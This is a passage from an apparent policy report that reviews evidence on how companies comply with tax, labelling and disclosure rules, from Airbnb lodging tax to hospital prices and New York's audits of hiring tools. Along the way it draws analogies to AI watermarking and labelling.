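The amount the agreements raised is less certain. The earlier paper put the gain at $69 or more per property per month, while the later one estimated that cities had been losing $178 per property per year. Much of the difference arises because the earlier paper used about six nights a month per property and the later one used 1.4.

Airbnb had a financial reason not to collect the tax, since it earns money from bookings and guests booked more stays when they were untaxed and therefore cheaper. Its agreements to collect the tax were voluntary, but the researchers suggest that companies may sign them to avoid stricter rules, such as the ban New York City imposed on Airbnb in late 2016.

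Sales tax on online shopping followed a similar course. When an out-of-state seller didn't charge tax, American buyers were often supposed to declare the purchase themselves. Bibler, Teltser and Tremblay cite 2012 figures from the 27 states that let people do this on their income tax returns. Depending on the state, between 0.2% and 10.2% of returns declared any such tax. Not everyone owed it, but the share who did was surely much higher. Between 2011 and 2015, several states began making Amazon collect sales tax at checkout. In 2018 the Supreme Court allowed states to require the same of sellers with no physical presence in the state. States then made online marketplaces collect the tax for the many small businesses selling through them. Bibler, Grigolon and colleagues cite evidence from William Fox and co-authors that compliance became full or nearly full.

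### Asking manufacturers where their metal came from

Armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo earn money by selling or taxing minerals. To expose this trade, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 placed a duty at the other end of the supply chain. Companies that report to the SEC must disclose what they know about the origin of any tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold necessary to their products. A company first makes a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry". Depending on the result, it may also have to perform due diligence, a fuller investigation of where the metal came from and who handled it.

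A laptop maker may buy a circuit board from a supplier, which buys solder from another company, which buys tin from a smelter, which buys ore from a trader. The laptop maker knows only its own supplier. It can send out questionnaires, but the accuracy of each answer depends on information from the company one step further back.

GAO reviews a sample of the filings. According to its *Conflict Minerals*, about 63% of companies in 2023 reached a preliminary conclusion about the origin of their minerals through their inquiries. Of those that went on to due diligence, about 62% reported that they could not determine the source. Gold is especially hard to trace, according to International Trade Today's *GAO Report* (2024), because it does not come mixed with rock that a laboratory could test for its origin, and because smugglers usually take it out of the Congo before selling it to buyers outside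 Africa.

There is no sign that companies have steadily improved at tracing their minerals. GAO (2016) found that in 2015, 67% of those that performed due diligence could not confirm the source of their minerals, and about 97% could not tell whether the minerals had financed or benefited armed groups. GAO later reported that the share that could not determine the origin was 44% in 2020 and 53% in 2022. GAO's wording varied between years and its samples are small, so the rise since 2020 may be partly noise.

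Kavanagh reports in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says* that the number of companies filing fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022, then rose slightly to 1,017 in 2023. He also points out that the law does not penalize a company for discovering that its purchases supported conflict, but only requires it to report the fact. A company may therefore find something embarrassing if it keeps looking, but it can still file by reporting that it could not determine the origin. Enforcement has weakened as well. Skadden told companies in *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026) that they still had to make a good-faith effort to find the country of origin, but that enforcement relief remained in effect for some due diligence provisions.

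The filings can't show how many companies were unable to find out where their minerals came from and how many were content not to. Inability is plausible for smuggled gold, because an honest record of its origin may not exist. A determined buyer could probably learn more about a metal that passes through a known smelter. Many companies already rely on documents from smelters and on audits of them, so in effect they ask a party further upstream to do the reporting. It would be more natural to put the duty on smelters, but many are outside the United States, where the SEC has little power over them.

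### What the successful placements had in common

The parties that took on these duties successfully were few enough for a government to track. They knew the fact they had to disclose, kept records of it because their business required them to, and stood to lose something if they failed. An employer that reports wages also fits this description. The table compares the successful parties with two groups that did badly.

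| Party with the duty | Few parties | Knew the fact | Had records | Something to lose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel distributors adding dye | Fairly few | Whether the fuel was taxed, but not how buyers would use it | Yes | Yes | Much less evasion, some switching to undyed fuels |
| Fuel wholesalers paying tax | Fewer than retailers | Yes | Yes | Yes | More revenue than from retailers |
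| Airbnb paying lodging tax | One | Yes | Yes | Permission to operate | Practically full payment on the site |
| Airbnb hosts paying lodging tax | Many thousands | Yes | Yes | Little, since cities seldom found them | Almost no payment |
| Manufacturers reporting the origin of metals | About a thousand | Often not | Only of their own purchases | Little, if they reported that they did not know | Many could not determine the origin |

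The list comes from the same few cases, so we would expect it to fit them. But it also overlaps with Kraakman's conditions for making gatekeepers liable, which he derived from quite different professions. Having few parties does not guarantee honesty, as the organised fuel frauds show.

The hosts' failure to comply shows that knowledge and records are not enough. Hosts knew exactly how many nights guests had stayed and what they had paid, and Airbnb's website kept the accounts. But hosts faced no serious risk of getting caught, whereas a city could find Airbnb, which had the same information.

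Manufacturers were also easy to find, and most are large companies with reputations to protect. They lacked knowledge, but they also had little to lose by admitting it, and it is impossible to tell from a single case which mattered more. Heavier penalties might have made them demand better records from their suppliers, as Chilean firms apparently did when they expected an audit. They might equally have stopped buying from the region or collected more paperwork of doubtful accuracy.

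Fuel distributors fit the list awkwardly because they could not tell whether a buyer would burn untaxed diesel in a furnace or a truck, which decided whether tax was due. With dye, they did not need to know. They only had to mark fuel sold untaxed, and an inspector could later see where it had ended up. An AI provider that marks its output likewise need not know whether a clip will become an advertisement, as long as somebody checks for the mark later. The incentives differ, however. Undyed diesel is normally taxed, so a distributor cannot help a customer by leaving out the dye unless somebody evades the tax on that fuel. An AI provider that leaves out its mark owes nothing extra and risks a penalty only if a regulator notices.

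## How manufacturers respond to product labelling rules

Labelling rules lead manufacturers to make changes, but not always the ones lawmakers intended. When Chile required warnings on sugary food, some cereal makers took out sugar. But some bakers responded to a US rule requiring a clearer declaration of sesame by adding it to bread that had never contained any. Other manufacturers have improved a product's test result without changing the product, put the disclosure where few shoppers will find it, or printed a warning without checking whether the product needed one.

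### Less sugar in Chilean cereal

In June 2016 Chile began requiring a warning on the front of processed foods with more than 22.5 grams of sugar or 350 kilocalories per 100 grams. A food above both limits carries two warnings, and similar limits apply to sodium and saturated fat. *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and Otero, 2023) compares the nutritional content of 94 breakfast cereals before and after the rule. It also tracks the purchases of 524,000 regular customers of Walmart, Chile's largest food retailer, from 2015 to 2018.

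In 2016, 55 cereals were above the calorie limit. By 2018, 13 of them were no longer above it, and 8 of those were right at the limit. Of the 27 cereals above the sugar limit, 9 dropped below it, including 6 that ended up with between 20 and 22.5 grams. Firms also bunch below tax and accounting thresholds, but a cereal can get under the sugar limit only by containing less sugar, which is what the government wanted. Average sugar content fell by 11.5% and average calories by 2.8%, weighted by each cereal's revenue before the rule.

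Barahona and colleagues had no similar country without labels to compare these changes with, and manufacturers might have cut some sugar anyway. But a general shift towards healthier food wouldn't explain why so many recipes ended up just under the government's limits.

The manufacturers had good reason to avoid a warning, because sales of labelled cereals fell by 26% relative to unlabelled ones. Sales of cereals that people had wrongly thought were low in calories fell by about 40% and did not recover. For cereals that people already expected to be high in calories, the drop faded within about six months. The researchers measured Chileans' earlier beliefs only indirectly, through a 2019 survey of 1,500 people in Argentina.

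They then used a model to estimate how much shoppers gained. A large part of the estimated gain came from changes to the cereal. If manufacturers had changed nothing, the labels would have been worth about 27 cents per customer per year, or 1.1% of what the average customer spent on cereal. Letting manufacturers change their prices reduces the gain to 25 cents. Letting them change their recipes too raises it to 46 cents, or 1.8% of spending, even though healthier recipes cost more to make and push up prices.

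Even so, shoppers gained only 8% of what they would have gained from knowing exactly what was in each cereal. A warning does not distinguish a cereal just over the limit from one far above it. Bunching also makes the absence of a warning less informative, because many unlabelled cereals are now just under the limit. Chilean shoppers the researchers interviewed did not seem to realise this.

The best limit also depends on how manufacturers respond. In a simplified version of the model that considers only sugar, a limit of 16.5 grams would help shoppers most if recipes stayed the same. If manufacturers can change their recipes, the best limit is 8.5 grams, which increases the gain by 20%. These estimates assume that the new recipes taste the same as the old ones, so they don't count any loss to shoppers who miss the sugar.

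Cereal may also have been an unusually favourable case. In *Food Labeling Policies*, a follow-up covering more kinds of food, Barahona, Otero and Otero Ruiz-Tagle estimate that people consumed 9% less sugar and 6% fewer calories. Bunching varied widely between categories, probably because some foods are harder to reformulate than others. The frying-pan shop could also reformulate, by filming a real cook instead of generating one.

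### More sesame in American bread

Since January 2023 the FASTER Act has required American manufacturers to declare sesame as a major allergen by naming it clearly in the ingredient list or in a "contains" statement beside it. Before then, the FDA, the federal agency that regulates most food labels, already required them to list sesame as an ingredient, with a few exceptions. Manufacturers do not have to declare traces that get in by accident, and a "may contain" statement is voluntary, according to Daily Intake's *Implementation of FASTER Act Poses Challenge for Industry* (2023).

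The law requiring food producers to label sesame as an allergen caused difficulties for factories that make products with and without it. A bakery that makes seeded and plain buns on the same equipment, for example, has to keep stray seeds out of the plain ones. Many manufacturers, especially bakers, found it simpler and cheaper to add sesame to the plain product and declare it on the label, according to food industry experts in the Los Angeles Times' *New label law has unintended effect* (2022). CBS News' *Food producers now must label sesame as an allergen* names Olive Garden, Wendy's and Chick-fil-A among the companies that added sesame, along with bread makers that supply shops and schools.

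These companies followed the law and labelled their products accurately. But people with sesame allergies, whom the law was supposed to help, could no longer eat some of the bread they had been buying. The American Bakers Association defended the practice as a matter of consumer safety, the magazine Allergic Living reports, while the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, criticised the FDA for not actively opposing it. The bakers have a point, since bread that openly contains sesame is less dangerous to someone with an allergy than bread with undeclared traces, though bread that reliably contains none would be better still.

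The evidence on sesame is much weaker than the evidence from Chile. Reporters identified some large companies that had added sesame and asked experts why, but they did not count the affected products or measure changes in prices and sales, so their reports do not show how common the practice became.

Different incentives probably explain much of the contrast between the two countries. A cereal maker could avoid a warning by removing a few grams of sugar, while a baker had to keep out almost every sesame seed. The warning also put off many cereal buyers, whereas a sesame declaration matters mainly to the small minority who are allergic, so bakers could accept the label without losing many customers. A publisher worried that it might overlook traces of AI in its photographs could likewise run every picture through an AI editor and label them all.

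### Cars that save fuel mainly in the test

The European Union uses a laboratory test to rate new cars by their carbon dioxide emissions, which depend on how much fuel they burn. The ratings inform buyers, and regulators also use them to judge whether manufacturers meet their emission limits. A manufacturer therefore benefits from a better laboratory result even if the car burns just as much fuel on the road.

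Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, found a steep rise in this kind of gaming. 2014 models used on average over 50% more fuel on the road than in the laboratory, according to the Cato Institute's research summary of the same title. The rise in this gap implies that about 65% of the apparent improvement in fuel economy since the policy began was false.

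Reynaert and Sallee measured the gap but could not observe manufacturers preparing cars for the test. Drivers could in principle have caused some of the increase by driving faster or using more air conditioning. However, the pattern persisted when the researchers controlled for other factors, and it was similar for all the carmakers, so manufacturers' response to the policy is a more likely explanation than a change in the habits of one brand's customers.

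The researchers estimate that car buyers gained overall from the gaming. Improving a test result costs less than building a more efficient car, and manufacturers pass some of the saving on through lower prices. Buyers then spend more on fuel than they expected, but in most of the simulations the lower prices more than made up for this. This estimate excludes climate damage. Extrapolated to all of Europe, the missing emission reductions were worth about $1.2 billion a year from 2010 to 2014, at $40 per ton of carbon.

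An AI provider could game a watermark test by making its watermark survive the crops and compressions that the testers use, but few others.

### Trans fat that rounds down to zero

Some rules let manufacturers state a misleading figure without any trickery in the laboratory. American nutrition labels must state how much trans fat a food contains, because trans fat raises the risk of heart disease. If a serving contains less than 0.5 grams, the manufacturer states the amount as zero. Someone who eats five servings of biscuits with 0.4 grams per serving has eaten 2 grams of trans fat from a packet that declares none.

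The rounding rule gives a manufacturer whose biscuits contain 0.6 grams per serving a strong reason to cut the amount to 0.4, but little reason to go further. As with Chilean cereal, the cut is a real improvement. But the Chilean warning showed only which side of a limit a food was on, while a zero on a nutrition label looks like a measurement. Federal rules on serving sizes limit how far a manufacturer can lower the figure just by declaring a smaller serving.

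Researchers who compare labels before and after such a rule will find more that list zero trans fat, but they need laboratory tests to measure how much remains in the products. Checking for unlawful labels would not reveal the problem, because these labels comply with the rule. This matters less now that the FDA has barred manufacturers from using partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of artificial trans fat.

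If a labelling law exempts small AI edits, a creator could make a large alteration through a series of small ones.

### Disclosure behind a QR code

In 2016 the US Congress ordered the Department of Agriculture to write a national disclosure rule for genetically modified food, which the law calls "bioengineered". Manufacturers could choose between text, a symbol and a digital link, which in practice usually meant a QR code. The code had to come with the words "Scan here for more food information" and a telephone number, so shoppers could not tell from reading such a packet that the information was about genetic modification.

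Some manufacturers liked the codes because they saved space on the packet, according to FoodNavigator-USA's *Digital GMO disclosure faces significant but manageable challenges, USDA study* (2017). Opponents thought the codes obscured the information. Outsiders would struggle to tell these motives apart, since a manufacturer short of space and one with something to hide would print the same code.

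Congress also required a study of whether shoppers could use digital links, and the consulting firm Deloitte carried it out. USDA's *Study of Electronic or Digital Link Disclosure* (2017) draws on more than 150 observations and in-depth discussions, and on nearly 1,000 crowdsourced participants. All of them wanted to know whether food was bioengineered.

When researchers watched people try to get the information from a digital link, technical problems stopped nearly all of them. About 85% struggled with the scanning apps. In 40 in-depth conversations, no shopper both recognised the code and associated it with food information. Many assumed such codes were for marketing. None of the 42 shops the researchers visited had a scanner customers could use instead of a phone.

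Of the respondents, 62% had mentioned no difficulty that might keep them from getting the information, so a survey alone would have made the codes look much more useful than they were.

Some of these results are out of date, because many phones in 2017 needed a separate app to read a QR code and most phone cameras now do it automatically. But easier scanning doesn't help people who think the code leads to an advertisement. The participants were also more motivated than ordinary shoppers, who would probably have found the disclosure even less often. The study tested whether people could access the information and does not show how many manufacturers later chose a code over plain text.

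USDA accepted that the codes did not give shoppers sufficient access, but kept them, arguing that the law required it to offer a digital option. It also let manufacturers invite shoppers to text for the information instead of providing a code, but a manufacturer could still rely on a code alone.

Retailers and campaigners sued. In 2022 a district court found both the code rule and the text-message rule unlawful, but left them in force to avoid disruption. In *Natural Grocers v. Rollins* (2025), the Ninth Circuit reversed the decision to leave them in force. The court was not persuaded that striking down the code rule would cut shoppers off from the information, because USDA had found that the codes did not give adequate access. It told the district court to strike down both rules for the future.

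The lower court did so on 3 August 2026. *More ultraprocessed foods could carry GMO labels after court ruling* (Zimmerman, 2026) reports that USDA must rewrite its standard before 2028 and that the judge refused the agency's request for another year. The deadline for manufacturers to stop relying on the codes will therefore fall more than ten years after the study.

The study also considered invisible watermarks printed into a package's design and warned that shoppers might not know there was anything to scan. Viewers will have the same difficulty with AI watermarks unless platforms or other software check for them automatically.

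### Ingredients that no longer count

USDA's rule also narrowed the range of foods that needed a disclosure. The 2016 law defines a bioengineered food as one that contains modified genetic material. Refining can remove so much of this material that ordinary tests no longer detect it, and USDA decided that such food contained none. Oil from modified corn could therefore be sold without a disclosure even if other food from the same crop needed one.

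The exemption follows the wording of the definition fairly closely. It makes sense for shoppers who care about what is physically in the food, but much less sense for those who object to how farmers grow the crop, because refining the oil does not change how the crop was grown. According to the Center for Food Safety's *Federal Court Sides with the Public's Right to Know* (2026), highly refined foods make up about 70% of all genetically modified ingredients. The organisation's lawyers represented the plaintiffs, so the estimate is not neutral, but refined oils and sugars are clearly a large part of the market. The American Farm Bureau Federation and two sugar beet associations joined the case on the department's side.

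The Ninth Circuit held that USDA had made a legal error by generally excluding these foods, and told the agency to reconsider in light of other powers Congress had given it. Zimmerman expects the ruling to affect products such as crisps and soft drinks, though how many will need a disclosure depends on the new rule. The judges let USDA insist on the word "bioengineered", even though the agency had acknowledged that terms like "GMO" were more familiar. A shopper looking for "GMO" on a packet might therefore overlook a disclosure that complies with the law.

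Manufacturers of refined ingredients could qualify for the exemption without changing their products or hiding anything, although they had to keep records showing that the modified material was undetectable. An AI law that defined synthetic content as content with a detectable mark would similarly stop applying to a file once the mark was lost.

### Warnings that cost less than a test

California's Proposition 65, which voters approved in 1986, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to chemicals on a state list. The list includes chemicals that cause cancer only in animals, according to a court opinion published by FindLaw. For food, a business can comply by using a standard warning that names the chemical and describes it as "known to the State of California to cause cancer". The warning does not have to state how much of the chemical the food contains or how likely it is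 to harm anyone.

A business does not have to give a warning if exposure to a listed chemical is low enough, but in a lawsuit it has to prove that the exposure is that low. Private parties can bring these lawsuits and keep part of any penalty. Suppose a small manufacturer of roasted nuts suspects that its product contains traces of a listed chemical. It could pay a laboratory to measure them, and then perhaps pay lawyers and experts to defend the result. Adding a warning to the packet costs almost nothing, and there is no comparable penalty for warning people about a negligible risk. The manufacturer may therefore print the warning without finding out whether it is necessary, so shoppers learn little from it about the actual risk.

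Some businesses instead remove the chemical, especially if they don't want the word "cancer" on their packaging. But this incentive weakens as more products carry the warning, because each manufacturer then loses less by using it.

Researchers can easily count the warnings, but finding out how many are needless is much harder because they would have to test products that the manufacturers chose not to test. Even if a test showed that a warning was needless, it would not reveal why the business added it. The business may have misunderstood the law or followed a lawyer's advice to take no chances. The incentive to overwarn is therefore clearer than its effect. The same incentive could lead an advertising agency that can't trace the origin of every stock picture to put an AI label on all its work.

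## How many comply when disclosure depends on the discloser

Compliance can be very low when people decide for themselves whether to disclose and officials rarely check. By one estimate, influencers disclosed about 4% of the paid posts they wrote about large brands on Twitter. Roughly half of American hospitals followed the federal rules on publishing prices. Political advertisers declared about 95% of their ads on Facebook, which reviews ads before they run.

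To calculate rates like these, researchers need to know how many disclosures people owed and how many they made. The number owed is harder to find, because an influencer who hides a payment also hides the reason a disclosure was due. The studies find this number in different ways, but researchers could not find it for New York City.

### Paid posts by influencers

American advertising rules require people paid to promote a brand on social media to say so clearly, for example with the hashtag #ad. For *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?* (2025), Ershov, He and Seiler collected Twitter posts from 2014 to 2021 that mentioned any of 268 brands with large followings. About 773,000 of the posts carried a disclosure and 100.7 million did not.

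The researchers trained a program to recognise paid posts by their wording. The examples of paid posts were the disclosed ones, which often contained phrases like "use code" and "limited edition". The examples of ordinary posts were undisclosed ones that contained common casual phrases like "last night" and none of the most common advertising phrases. The researchers deleted these phrases before training so the program had to learn from the rest of the text.

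On examples it had not seen, the program correctly flagged 89.2% of paid posts and wrongly flagged 8.2% of ordinary ones. It then flagged 24% of the remaining undisclosed posts, and the researchers corrected this figure for false alarms and missed posts. If s is the true share of paid posts among them, the program should flag a share of 0.892s + 0.082(1 − s). This equals 0.24 when s is just under 0.2, which implies about 19 million undisclosed paid posts, or 96% of all paid posts.

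The 8.2% is the weak point because the researchers measured it on posts they had chosen for their casual language. A fan excited about a new phone may sound more like an advertiser. If the program wrongly flagged 20% of ordinary posts, the same calculation would put the undisclosed share at 88%. If it wrongly flagged about 23.5%, the undisclosed share would fall to 50%. To test for this error, the researchers retrained the program using random undisclosed posts as the ordinary examples. Some of those posts were probably paid for, which would teach the program to overlook paid posts, but the undisclosed share still came to 82%. When the researchers had ChatGPT choose the examples, it came to 97%.

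Affiliate links earn the creator a commission when a viewer buys something, so researchers can tell that a disclosure is due without relying on anyone's wording. Mathur, Narayanan and Chetty (2018) studied these links on YouTube and Pinterest in *Endorsements on Social Media*. According to Ershov and colleagues, the study found no disclosure in 93% of cases on YouTube and 95% on Pinterest. Affiliate links are only one kind of paid promotion, but the agreement between two such different methods makes the Twitter estimate more believable.

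The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the American rules, became stricter during the period the Twitter study covers. It issued guidance for social media in 2015, took action against several brands, and sent reminders to 90 prominent influencers and marketers in 2017. Yet the average brand's undisclosed share fell only from 98.4% in 2014 to 94.4% in 2021. The study had no comparison group, so even this small improvement may have had other causes.

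The FTC mainly learned of violations from consumers' complaints, and people can't complain about an advertisement they don't recognise as one. When Ershov and colleagues removed the hashtags from disclosed posts, 34% of the Twitter users they surveyed could not tell that the posts were paid for. The penalties were also light. The FTC had fined no influencers and only one brand, the tea company Teami, which paid $1 million, while a celebrity could earn about $250,000 for a single post.

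In December 2019 the FTC told influencers to put the disclosure at the beginning of a post. Only nine of the 268 brands showed a sharp change in where the hashtag appeared. Their undisclosed share also fell by about 39 percentage points relative to the other brands. The nine were mostly older companies in traditional industries, such as Best Buy and Disney. Every brand was subject to the same instruction, so these companies probably took the rules more seriously.

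Influencers in Europe also disclose irregularly. In 2024 the European Commission and consumer authorities in 24 countries published a review of 576 influencers. ICPEN's *Investigation of the Commission and consumer authorities* reports that 97% posted commercial content but only 20% systematically disclosed it. The share of undisclosed posts could be well below 80%, because an influencer who labelled nine paid posts in ten would not count as disclosing systematically. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, only 34% of the influencers' profiles made the disclosure visible without a further step, such as clicking "read more". The Law Society of Ireland's *Influencers face probes after EU-wide sweep* (2024) reports that national authorities planned to investigate more than 300 of the influencers.

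*Influencer Self-Disclosure Practices on Instagram* (Bertaglia, Goanta and colleagues, 2024) found that German influencers disclosed most of their sponsored posts, and attributed this to Germany's unusually strict rules on influencers. In its American sample, 88% of sponsored posts were undisclosed. A separate study of German influencers by Ershov found that 40% to 60% of sponsored posts were undisclosed, more than Bertaglia and colleagues found in Germany but still far below the American figure.

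Disclosed posts got less engagement than undisclosed ones in both countries, so Germans probably didn't disclose more simply because disclosure had no downside for them. But the countries differ in many other ways, and neither study can show how much of the gap is due to the law.

### Political ads on Facebook

Facebook's own rules require political advertisers in many countries to confirm their identity, declare their ads as political and name who paid for them. For *An Audit of Facebook’s Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022) collected 33.8 million ads from 215,030 pages between July 2020 and February 2021. To avoid judging millions of ads, they identified the pages of politicians, parties and similar organisations, which must declare every ad they run.

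These pages declared about 95% of their 2.6 million ads. They left 122,973 undeclared, and Facebook caught 6,010 of those, or 4.9%, within two weeks.

The 95% is probably too high. The researchers followed only pages with at least one ad that the advertiser had declared or Facebook had detected, so they would have missed a politician who never declared an ad and was never caught. The 4.9% understates how many undeclared ads Facebook stops, because it excludes ads rejected before they ran. Facebook said it had rejected about 3.3 million submissions aimed at the United States between March and Election Day because the advertisers had not completed the authorisation process.

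Facebook also took down many ads that were not political. Three of the researchers read a random sample of 300 American ads that it had removed as undeclared political ads. They judged 55% non-political and 22% political, and could not agree on the rest. Almost a quarter of the 300 advertised ordinary products or services. A shop called Mayors apparently had an ad removed because of its name. The disagreements were mostly about social-issue ads, which count as political only if they seek to influence public opinion. Facebook therefore could not have solved the problem just by making its detector more sensitive, because it would probably have removed even more legitimate ads.

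In the United States, less than 1% of political pages' ads were neither declared by the page nor caught by Facebook. In Argentina, North Macedonia and Malaysia, the share was between 30% and 45%. The American share was low because political pages there declared almost all their ads. They may have declared so many because Facebook screened new ads more strictly in the United States, or because journalists and opponents were watching the 2020 election closely. Le Pochat and colleagues see the gap between countries as evidence that Facebook enforces its rules better in the United States, but Facebook caught only 3.7% of the ads that American political pages failed to declare, slightly below its worldwide rate.

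Removing ads did little to change the worst offenders' behaviour. Of the 75 pages with the most removals, 22 later declared a larger share of their ads, but 12 of those improved only briefly. Another 48, mostly news aggregators, declared hardly any ads throughout. All 75 went on advertising. A Danish taxpayer caught by an audit had to pay the missing tax, whereas these advertisers usually lost only an ad that had already run for a day or two.

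### Hospital prices in the United States

Since January 2021, American hospitals have had to publish their prices, including those they negotiate with insurers. Many would rather keep them private, because an insurer that learns a competitor pays less can demand the same discount. Each hospital must post a machine-readable file of prices for all its items and services, and a separate display that shows patients the prices of services they can schedule in advance, according to National Law Review.

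The price transparency rule applies to practically every hospital, so researchers counting compliance knew who owed a disclosure, but they had to decide what counted as compliance. Dermatology Times' *Most Hospitals Not Complying with Price Transparency Rules, Study Finds* reports on a Johns Hopkins University study in which 55% of more than 3,500 hospitals were not complying in the first five months of 2021. A later study, *One-Tenth of the Top 50 Pediatric Orthopedic Hospitals Provide Compliant Price Transparency*, found that only five of 50 leading children's hospitals met every requirement for each of 15 common procedures. Accepting any posted price file as compliance would have produced a much higher rate.

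Some hospitals posted their prices but made them hard to find. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds had added code that kept their price pages out of search results. An inspector with the right web address would still have found nothing missing. The food manufacturers who put their disclosures behind a QR code had likewise published information without giving people a practical way to reach it.

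In January 2022 the regulator, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), increased the penalties. According to *Provision of Hospital Price Information After Increases in Financial Penalties*, the maximum changed from $300 a day for every hospital to a sliding scale of $300 to $5,500 a day. For the largest hospitals, the maximum penalty for a full year's violation rose from about $110,000 to about $2 million. CMS also barred hospitals from hiding their price files from search engines.

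Almost three years later, many hospitals were still breaking the rules. The federal health department's inspector general examined 100 hospitals and found that 37 had failed to meet at least one requirement (HHS OIG, *Not All Selected Hospitals Complied With the Hospital Price Transparency Rule*, November 2024). From this sample, the inspector general estimated that 46% of the 5,879 hospitals under the rule were not complying, according to Health Law Weekly's *OIG Flags Gaps in Hospital Compliance with Price Transparency Requirements* (2024). The estimate is higher than 37%, presumably because the auditors gave some kinds of hospital more weight when they scaled up their results. Of the 100 hospitals, 34 had problems with the file for software and 14 with the display for patients, according to Healthcare Dive.

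The fall from 55% to 46% doesn't measure the effect of the larger penalties. The two studies covered different groups of hospitals and applied different tests, and hospitals had more time to prepare before the second. The ban on hiding prices from search engines also took effect at the same time as the penalties, so it is even harder to separate their effects. But the audit shows that a much larger maximum fine was not enough to make all hospitals comply.

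The inspector general blamed weak oversight and said CMS lacked the staff to review hospitals. The posted prices may also be wrong. GAO found that CMS had no assurance that the prices were complete and accurate. CMS had said it did not have the resources to check them all, and GAO suggested checking a random sample or the hospitals most likely to have problems.

### Hiring tools in New York City

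New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies to employers who use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. These employers must have an independent auditor test the tool for racial and sex bias every year, post a summary of the results and notify job applicants of its use. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers for these disclosures in October and November 2023. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer.

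Among the 391 employers, the researchers found 13 notices and, after also writing to the employers, a total of 18 audit reports. Only 11 employers had posted both. About 5% had posted an audit, but this is not a compliance rate, because nobody outside the companies knew how many of the 391 the law covered.

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. An employer is covered if it gives the tool's score more weight than any other factor, but may not be if it gives another factor equal weight. Outsiders can't see how much weight an employer gives the score.

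A missing audit therefore has several possible explanations. The employer may use no such tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover how it uses one. It may have posted the audit somewhere obscure, be waiting for an auditor or never have heard of the law. It may also be withholding an unfavourable audit. Only some of these are breaches, so an outsider can confirm that some employers comply but cannot show that the others don't. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

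The researchers asked the employers for corrections and received 26 replies. In 23 of them, the employer said the law did not apply to it. One company said it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. This is lawful avoidance, and it may or may not help applicants, because human recruiters can also be biased and need not publish an audit.

Employers seem to have chosen not to post bad results. The audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's ratio is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat anything lower as evidence of a discriminatory effect. In the audits Wright and colleagues collected, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed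 for a related study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

Employers had a financial reason to hide bad audits. The city's fines could reach $1,500 a day per violation, or about $550,000 a year, but publishing a bad audit could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. Good tools could also explain the results, so the numbers alone do not prove that employers hid bad audits.

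The disclosures were still rare a year later. Gerchick and colleagues searched for hundreds of hours over more than a year, and by November 2024 they had found 116 audits. The audits covered about 2% of the 500 largest American companies, although more than 98% of these companies used software to manage job applications, according to an industry report. Not all such software scores candidates, so the share that owed an audit may be lower. The search may also have missed some audits, because the city kept no public collection of them and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

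New York relied on complaints to enforce the law. When Wright and colleagues published their study, they knew of no complaints to the responsible department. Applicants might not have realised that software had assessed them, and those who did could not tell whether the law covered it.

The State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of the test calls never reached the right department. The department had checked 32 employers' posted audits and identified one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases in the same audits. The small number of complaints and violations on record is therefore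 weak evidence of how many employers were obeying the law.

A researcher looking for unlabelled deepfakes in Europe will face a problem like the one in New York, because an unlabelled AI image may not meet the legal definition of a deepfake.

### What raised compliance

| Disclosure | How researchers knew it was due | What they found | Main form of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid posts on Twitter | Estimated from wording | About 4% disclosed, or 18% on the most cautious estimate | Consumer complaints |
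| Political ads on Facebook | The advertiser was a known political actor | About 95% declared | Platform reviews ads before they run |
| US hospital prices | The rule covers practically all hospitals | About 54% complied fully in the 2024 audit | Regulator with few staff for reviews |
| New York hiring tools | They could not know | 5% of sampled employers posted an audit | Complaints |

Compliance was highest where somebody checked without waiting for a complaint. Facebook reviews every ad before it runs, and the rejected submissions suggest that this screening stopped many undeclared ads. But political advertisers also differ from influencers. Their names are public, their opponents watch them, and voters often already know that they are politicians, so they lose little by declaring an ad. The table therefore can't show how much of the difference in compliance is due to screening. The randomised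 audit letters in Denmark and Chile are better evidence that people disclose more when they expect a check. New York's review of 32 posted audits shows that inspections also have to be competent.

The evidence for larger fines is weaker. Influencers had almost no reason to expect any fine, and neither did New York employers when nobody complained. The hospital counts don't isolate the effect of the larger penalties from that of everything else that changed.

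A public list of who must disclose makes non-compliance measurable and shows inspectors where to look, but it does not make anyone comply, as the hospitals show. Wright and colleagues recommend a consistent format for New York's audits, a central place to publish them, and a simpler definition that covers any tool producing a score or ranking, however the employer uses it. These changes would make missing audits much easier to spot, but the New York studies do not test whether more employers would then comply.

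Disclosure can also fall when it starts to have worse consequences. After the November 2020 election, Facebook temporarily banned political ads in the United States, so an advertiser that declared an ad as political could no longer run it. Le Pochat and colleagues found that 1,018 pages that had run only declared political ads before the election ran 71,426 undeclared ads after it. Some of these ads may not have been political, but the researchers thought most very likely were. Facebook caught only 3% of the ads run after the election by five pages that had previously declared nearly all their ads and then stopped.

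## What audits of AI marking and labelling have found

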